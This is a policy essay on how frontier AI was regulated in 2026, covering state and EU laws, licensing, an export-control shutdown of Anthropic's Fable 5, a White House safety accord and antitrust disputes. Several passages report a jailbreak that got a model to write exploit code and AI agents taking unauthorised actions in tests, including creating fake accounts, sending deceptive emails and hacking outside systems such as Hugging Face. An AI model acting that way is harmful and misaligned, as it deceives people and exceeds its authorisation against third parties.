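Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, and they may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's frontier model does not seem to be covered, because the definition depends on the compute the company itself used.

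California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. New York allows 72 hours, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Large developers will also have to register with the office and help pay for it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Illinois will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such rule in the country (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

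None of this is licensing, because the developer writes its own framework and no official has to approve it. New York came closer in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act replaced that prohibition with disclosure duties and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

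The remaining fines are tiny for the companies that would pay them. Anthropic expected revenue of about $1 million every 12 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The laws probably have more effect through publicity, whistleblower protection and the risk of lawsuits over false statements.

The EU's rules are stricter. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, although the developer can contest this. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.3 billion for a company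 that earned Anthropic's second-quarter revenue in every quarter. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These rules are still not a licensing system, because a developer can release a model before the Commission acts.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

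### The case against licensing

*Regulatory capture* happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs, often by keeping rivals out. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the best-known argument that AI licensing could lead to capture in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a finished product. Nobody can guarantee that a computer, or a model that users can modify freely, will never help a criminal. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety at the level of the model will have to stop the public from getting full access. Large companies and governments will keep that access, making them much more powerful than people limited to a restricted product. Such concentrated power attracts people who want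 to abuse it, and thieves may take the models anyway. Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and let many people study the models and build defences.

The argument is strongest against licences that would in effect ban open-weight models, and weaker against tests for a few specific dangers. Anyone may own a computer but not anthrax, and a model that reliably helped an amateur produce anthrax would be somewhere between the two. Howard's confidence in broad access also depends on defenders being able to use a new ability as quickly as attackers. That may be true of software, where a company can fix a flaw within days of finding it, but vaccines take much longer.

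OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave critics more reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. There is also a general reason to expect regulatory capture. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Having few frontier developers makes them easy to supervise, but it also makes it easy for them to agree on what to ask of a regulator.

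In 2026 the most prominent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for legal changes that would let them slow down together, Sacks replied that they were free to slow down on their own and should stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also did not want an approval process to replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm that defective products cause.

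The dispute became more specific in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks said in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he repeated that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large firms would.

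Advocates of stricter regulation attacked the same draft as too weak. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would also override some state laws and let labs pay the evaluators who test them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

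Both criticisms could be right, because a bill can impose paperwork that start-ups struggle to afford and still place few real limits on the company that drafted it. Evaluators paid by the companies they assess are a familiar weak point. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from banks whose mortgage securities they rated too highly. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, The New Republic's Timothy Noah (2026) sensibly argues that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

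Sacks's alternative, product liability, also has a weakness. It works best for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, and no company could pay for a pandemic. A government can combine liability with regulation. From 9 December, the EU will hold software makers strictly liable for defective products, alongside the AI Act.

### Do thresholds protect small firms?

The usual reply to the capture argument is that the rules exempt small companies. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and its $500 million revenue test exempts almost every start-up from most duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would do the same. The objection to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold therefore applies when compute is the only test, as in the EU, and lawmakers could largely answer it by adding a revenue or spending test. Spending is the better measure because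 a revenue test alone would miss a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing.

There is little direct evidence on compliance costs, because California's law is less than a year old and the other two states' laws have not taken effect. The added cost is probably small for the leading developers, since California's legislature found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. To take invented figures, a compliance cost of $5 million a year would equal about 0.01% of a $40 billion annual compute budget but 10% of a start-up's $50 million budget. An exemption for small developers therefore matters much more than the exact list of duties.

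Privacy law gives some indication of what happens without an exemption for small firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the technology companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market was 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The regulation applied to large and small firms alike, so this supports both Sacks's general point and the exemptions that would address it.

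Engine, a group that represents start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules for frontier models also affect the smaller companies that build on them. Disclosure duties can't add much to the price of a model. A licensing requirement could affect start-ups much more, because a start-up may lose its product if the underlying model fails a review or waits months for one.

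The industry's response to frontier rules is mixed evidence on whether they mainly protect large companies. If they did, most of those companies should have welcomed them. In California, Anthropic supported SB 53, but two technology trade groups opposed it and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills and then endorsed the Illinois bill. Support for disclosure rules is also weak evidence about licensing, because a company that already publishes its safety framework loses almost nothing when the law requires it.

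### Would licences keep newcomers out?

Exemptions from licensing protect small companies only while they stay small. A newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier has to exceed the exemption threshold, and it would then need a license, while its rivals would already have theirs.

American telephone regulation shows how licensing can go wrong. In 1963 the company that became MCI asked the FCC for permission to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T objected, and the FCC did not approve the link until 1969, by four votes to three. MCI later became one of AT&T's main rivals in long-distance service. By contrast, xAI reached the frontier within 17 months of its founding, and even a one-year wait for a licence would have slowed it badly.

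Licensing would not be the main reason for having few frontier developers, because a company that can pay $1.7 billion for a training run can also pay for a safety review. Any harm to competition would come from delay and from vague standards that incumbents could use against a rival. Congress could limit both by writing the test narrowly, setting a deadline after which a licence is granted automatically, and forbidding officials to consider whether the market needs another competitor, which was the sort of question AT&T could argue about for years. An automatic deadline might let a dangerous model through if the reviewers ran out of time.

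Licences would probably do more harm to competition from open-weight models. A regulator may require developers to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once the public has downloaded the weights. American companies could then no longer publish the weights of any model that needed a licence, while Chinese companies could keep publishing theirs. Even more of the open models that people use would be Chinese, and the leading American developers would face less competition at home.

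Licensing is most defensible during the few months when only a handful of companies have a new AI capability, and for dangers that officials can define and test for. Even then, it works only if the tests are good. With so few developers, a regulator can examine every model closely, but its examiners will depend on those developers for access, expertise and often staff. If training becomes much cheaper, more developers will apply, and officials will have to choose between approving models they have not examined properly and making licenses harder to get.

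## How has Washington dealt with so few frontier firms?

No federal statute lets an agency license AI models, but in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration examined models before release, influenced who could use them first, and with a single letter forced one company to switch off its two best models. In September it brought six companies together to sign a common set of safety promises. Officials could work this way because they were dealing with a few companies, rather than the owners of 650,000 websites as on the early internet.

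### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defence against hackers. For example, Trump told officials to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. In the third section he gave several departments 60 days to create a system for new AI models with three parts:

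- *Classified tests.* Officials would measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- *Voluntary early access.* A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- *Trusted partners.* The developer and the government would choose together which organisations got the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

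The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the partners had the model to themselves for another month, the public would get it up to two months after the government did.

Trump added that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He also included the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review took 45 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

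Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, called the order "light-touch". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought it more significant because it set up a lasting process for reviewing models before release, even though participation was voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy might let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

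Officials have good reasons to classify the tests. A published hacking benchmark would help hostile governments, and a published threshold would let developers train models to score just below it. But classification conflicts with the predictable and simple legal environment the Clinton administration wanted for the internet, because a company can't predict how officials will apply a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

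### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on computer security. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic says that without the extra safeguards the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. For Fable 5, the company added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

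| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it cut off Americans too. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown soon after midnight.

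According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had interests of its own, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells competing models.

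Anthropic did not dispute that the technique worked, but argued that the results were harmless because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The technique was also narrow, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak that opened up the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because it expected people to find such jailbreaks in every company's models.

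The government did not publish its reasons. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could strip away the guardrails. That fear was reasonable, because without the guardrails the public product would be a powerful hacking tool. Someone who finds a small gap may later find a large one, and the government could not be sure that Amazon's researchers had found the worst one.

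Later events gave some support to the general worry. In July, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute recorded models taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which included creating fake accounts and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. But all of these incidents happened during tests, and none involved a stranger jailbreaking Fable 5, so they show that such models can be dangerous but not that the June order was justified.

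The best available technical evidence on the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted. On that evidence, the order was out of proportion to the flaw. The department could have asked for a fix first and acted only if Anthropic refused, because Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls and the government could have shut it off later.

Bove, citing Politico, reports that the administration also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. If that request came before the letter, officials did try a milder approach first, and the company learned what could follow a refusal.

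The dispute ended with a technical fix and several promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. It also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks to them quickly, and set aside computing power for government tests.

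Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Trump's order of 2 June had let each developer choose whether to grant early access, and within a month Anthropic had publicly promised to do so.

### Licensing by private letter

The department's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Exporters usually check published rules to see whether they need a licence. The act also lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, if officials find that the activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent these notices, called *"is-informed" letters*, to companies that sell chips and chipmaking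 equipment to China, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule.

The department had used private letters before, but they usually named particular customers. This one covered every foreign national, and it applied to a product that had needed no export licence three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic might have had a case in court. Since 2009 the department has advised cloud companies that supplying computing capacity is not in itself an export. Most people who use Fable 5 likewise receive only answers, not chips, software or model weights. The department could reply that the answers contain controlled technology, or that the law lets it require licenses for some services as well as goods. No judge has settled the question for AI models. A lawsuit would also have been slow and uncertain, because Congress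 exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary court review of agency actions, and complying was much cheaper for a company about to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without any known letter. The government asked it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and the company began with a limited release. OpenAI had good reason to comply, since its closest rival had just lost its best product for nearly three weeks.

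Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier developers as whole companies, argued that this amounted to licensing without published standards. The law supports Ball more than the June order suggests. In one section of the order, Trump denied creating a licence. But an "is-informed" letter is a notice that a licence is required, and its authority comes from a separate statute.

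These actions still differed from a licensing law, which would require every covered developer to apply before release. The government stopped one model after its launch and asked another company to proceed slowly, and those restrictions lasted weeks. However, under a licensing law the government would normally publish its tests, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals, and Anthropic had none of these protections. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

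Private letters also make it hard to tell caution from punishment. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that some people speculated as a result that the government was singling the company out. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is evidence against that, since OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon. But the letter to Anthropic was far harsher than the request to OpenAI, and nobody outside the government can check whether its evidence explains the difference.

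American courts have dealt with informal government pressure on a few intermediaries before. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors listing titles it thought unsuitable for young people, and noted that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court treated the letters as unconstitutional censorship. Courts have not decided how far the release of an AI model counts as speech, so the case may not protect a developer. It still shows why a request is hardly voluntary when it comes from an official who can seriously harm the recipient.

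### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary review system in early August and presented it to the leading developers at the White House, but decided not to publish it. The best account of its contents is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, which relies on people familiar with the talks.

The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. A developer submits a model that is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company's employees face limits on using it.

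That last rule would cover internal use, which a release permit misses. It would also seriously set back a developer that would otherwise spend the month using the model to help build its successor.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so smaller developers can skip the review and release faster. But some of them told Nolan that big customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The gap also weakens the framework as a security measure, since the government cannot review the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials rely on bargaining with companies that want something from them, which gives them little influence over a company like Moonshot.

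People on opposing sides of AI policy complained about the secrecy. Thierer of R Street, who opposes most AI regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. The group repeated its request for the framework's release to Trump on 9 September in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews instead of the security services. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) also criticises the NSA-led framework as secretive.

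The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that the White House may want to keep some details private. But it objects that outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluators are competent, so an approval may look like a favour to friends and a refusal like revenge on enemies. Officials could answer much of this criticism, without revealing test questions, by publishing which dangers they test for, who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal.

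The administration could do without written rules because there are so few frontier firms. A regulator of thousands of companies has to write its rules down because it cannot brief each one in person. With fewer than a dozen, it can explain the rules in a meeting, but companies that aren't invited may not know what the rules are.

### The September accord

By September several AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety pact. Trump called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House also called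 it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. It would give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into systems. Outside evaluators would assess the company's controls, and an independent board committee would review internal reports on those controls.

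The signers face no legal penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Writing for Cato, Londoño (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but also lists questions it leaves open.

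This resembles the Clinton administration's first principle, that the private sector should lead. But in 1997 the White House expected many competing firms to regulate themselves and private bodies to set common standards, whereas in 2026 a few chief executives signed a one-page document at the White House. The early internet's technical bodies were also unusually open. Anyone could join the mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote most of the network's protocols, and read every draft.

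Dealing with fewer firms has advantages. Six companies can agree on a text in weeks, and evaluators can examine each one closely. Self-regulation among the thousands of firms on the early internet was often patchy. The Clinton administration hoped websites would protect privacy voluntarily, but when the FTC surveyed them in 2000, only about a fifth of those that collected personal data followed its four basic privacy principles. The commission voted to ask Congress for a privacy law, but Congress never passed a general one.

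Game theory helps to explain why agreements among a few companies hold better. Suppose n equal companies agree on safe but slow behaviour and split a monthly profit of 1. A company that cheats takes the whole profit for one month, after which the agreement collapses and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next month's profit. Keeping the agreement earns 1/n every month, worth (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) in total, so a company keeps it if:

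(1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ must be at least 0.83 for six companies, but it would have to be at least 0.9998 for the 6,000 internet access providers of 1999, so almost any impatience would break the agreement among them.

The calculation assumes that the other companies can detect and punish cheating. Outside audits would help them detect it. But if one company could secretly build a self-improving model in a few months, it might get so far ahead that punishment wouldn't matter. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't restrain Chinese ones.

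The accord's first test was discouraging. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company had internal controls, but managers overruled them. An independent board committee might handle such warnings better if employees could reach it directly, but the accord relies on each company to set up its own.

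Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action in California that accuses it of breaking the state's computer-crime law in the Hugging Face incident. A company that might have to pay damages has a stronger reason to listen to its own safety staff.

The accord also has fewer signers than an earlier set of voluntary promises. In 2023, 15 companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Stability AI and Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, were among them but did not sign in 2026. Judging by what the companies published, they kept the 2023 promises unevenly, so having more signers doesn't guarantee that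 companies will comply.

Being left out does Cohere little harm while the promises are unenforceable. It would matter more if Congress later made them law, because the six signers would have shaped audits that suit companies with thousands of employees and several layers of management. It might also matter more if customers started asking suppliers whether they had signed.

### Antitrust law and the proposed slowdown

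Agreements among a few competitors are also what antitrust law was written to prevent. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow development of frontier models and improve safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

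Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They do not object if one company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

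*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including the exchange about a waiver. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement helps the plaintiffs show that the companies had a motive to agree, but it also helps the companies explain why separate decisions might never produce a slowdown, however dangerous the technology.

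The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the regional Bell companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the customers had mainly shown that the companies behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons. Four executives who praise an essay on the same day may only share an opinion. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if the companies had exchanged schedules or delayed models together.

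If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, a safety motive may not protect the companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and that only Congress can make an exception for an industry.

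Cooperation for the public good also warrants some suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies could similarly promise to delay dangerous models and end up delaying costly safety work or cheaper products.

Antitrust law therefore treats the various kinds of cooperation quite differently:

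| What companies might do | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Lawful |
| Companies jointly lobby Congress for rules | Lawful, even if the rules would hurt rivals |
| Companies share ways to test for dangerous abilities | Usually lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Companies promise outside audits, as in the accord | Usually lawful, but riskier if they shut out firms that refuse |
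| Companies agree when to train or release models | Serious risk, because they limit what customers can buy |

Presidential approval does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court ruled that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not provided. The September accord is probably legal because it deals with audits and controls, but the companies could not rely on it to cover a joint slowdown.

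The request for an exemption drew criticism from people who usually disagree. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collude. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the anti-monopoly side, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they propose a structure for safety talks.

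The companies may not need a new antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the dispute suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its contributors whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance would help most with sharing test methods and incident information. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because subscribers could still sue even if the FTC or the Justice Department promised not to.

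A better route for a slowdown may already exist. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. The government has to supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive plan would work. In 2020 officials used the law to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of masks and other equipment during the pandemic. A few frontier developers could meet under a similar agreement, with a government lawyer present and smaller companies such as Cohere invited. But the administration would have to want a slowdown, and in September Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

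## Should AI infrastructure be opened to rivals, as the telephone network was?

Tom Wheeler argues that the internet grew because the owners of its bottlenecks had to give newcomers access, and that governments should require the owners of AI's bottlenecks to do the same before those firms dominate everything built on top. The leading AI developers, by contrast, asked Washington in 2026 to loosen competition law so that they could slow down together.

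### Three bottlenecks and four remedies

Wheeler's January address, which Brookings published, starts from applications. Wheeler expects most of the gains from AI to come from specialised tools for medicine, manufacturing, education and other fields, and says that the makers of those tools depend on three things that a few companies control:

- *Data.* Companies can withhold it through proprietary formats or exclusive licences.
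- *Compute.* Cloud firms can favour some customers, bundle services together, tie customers in for years and keep their prices obscure.
- *Models.* A firm that builds on a closed model has to live with its developer's decisions. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly rewrites.

For data, Wheeler suggests portability, interoperability and shared access. For compute and models, Wheeler describes the problem much more precisely than the cure.

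Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly, and they propose remedies taken from the law of railways, power grids and telephone networks.

| Remedy | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Equal-terms service | OpenAI sells model access to a rival coding company on the terms its own coding product gets. Amazon rents accelerators to Cohere on the terms Anthropic gets |
| Separation | Google runs its cloud apart from Google DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft give up their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI |
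| Price rules | A regulator sets a maximum price for tokens or chip-hours |
| Public computing | A government buys accelerators and lets universities and small firms use them |

### Which parts of AI resemble a telephone line?

Access to a closed model is the closest match to the telephone network. The developer already sells it to thousands of customers at a published price, and serving one more has little effect on the others. The likely abuse, which lawyers call a *margin squeeze*, is also familiar. Suppose a developer charges $25 per million output tokens, and a rival's coding assistant uses ten million tokens per customer each month, so the rival pays $250 per customer. If the developer sells its own assistant, with the same usage, for $200 a month, a rival that matches this price loses money on every customer, however good its product is. A regulator can test for this by checking whether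 the developer's own assistant would be profitable if the developer had to pay the price it charges rivals.

Equal terms of access for rivals would be harder to define for AI than for telephone lines, which hardly changed for decades. Model developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs they buy. A regulator would have to decide whether that restriction protects the developer's investment or shuts out rivals.

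Accelerators are a poor match for telephone-style open access, because an hour that one customer uses is an hour nobody else can have. Suppose a cloud firm has 100,000 accelerators available and three developers each want 100,000. If the firm sells to the highest bidder, the richest developer gets them all, even though the terms were formally equal. If it shares them in proportion to the orders, each developer gets about 33,000. A developer that doubles its order then gets 50,000 and leaves the other two with 25,000 each, so all three have a reason to exaggerate their orders.

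Natural gas is a better precedent. In 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made interstate pipelines separate gas transport from gas sales, and let customers resell pipeline space they had reserved but did not need. A similar rule could let an AI company resell reserved chip-hours to anyone, including its cloud provider's competitors. The rule would help little during a shortage, when few customers have hours to spare.

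Price rules would suit AI even less. When regulators set the price of a telephone line, they could estimate the cost of a copper network that would last for decades. The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so a price ceiling based on January's costs would be about 3.6 times too high by July. The ceiling would probably have no effect on models that several companies can match. For a new frontier model, the regulator would have no comparable product from which to estimate a fair price.

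Separating cloud computing from model development has the clearest precedents, in the separate affiliates of the FCC's Computer Inquiries and the break-up of AT&T. It would remove Google's reason to favour its own models when it rents out chips. But it would also end cloud firms' investments in model developers, which probably helped OpenAI and Anthropic keep up with Google. A rule that kept the two businesses at arm's length inside one company would risk less than a forced sale.

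A company can share data without using it up, but it cannot recall the copies. In the early 2010s Facebook let outside apps collect information about users' friends. Around 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, and data on up to 87 million people reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An open-data rule for AI would need consent and security conditions that the telephone rules never needed.

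### What competition authorities have done

No authority has imposed anything like the old telephone duties on AI companies. The most ambitious action so far came on 8 December 2026, when the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts standing duties on the largest online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades, their proprietary features make it hard for customers to leave, and their large investments in AI reinforce this position. The companies have six months to comply.

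Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has a point about AI, since Google owns more AI chips than anyone else. But leaving Google out makes sense under the Commission's criteria, because the rules were written for the ordinary cloud business, where Google is smaller.

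The act bars gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them, which could protect an AI developer that rents from Amazon. It also limits how much they can obstruct customers who want to switch. However, its duty to give access on fair and non-discriminatory terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. So even after June 2027, a European start-up will have no right to Amazon's accelerators, though it will find it easier to leave Amazon's cloud.

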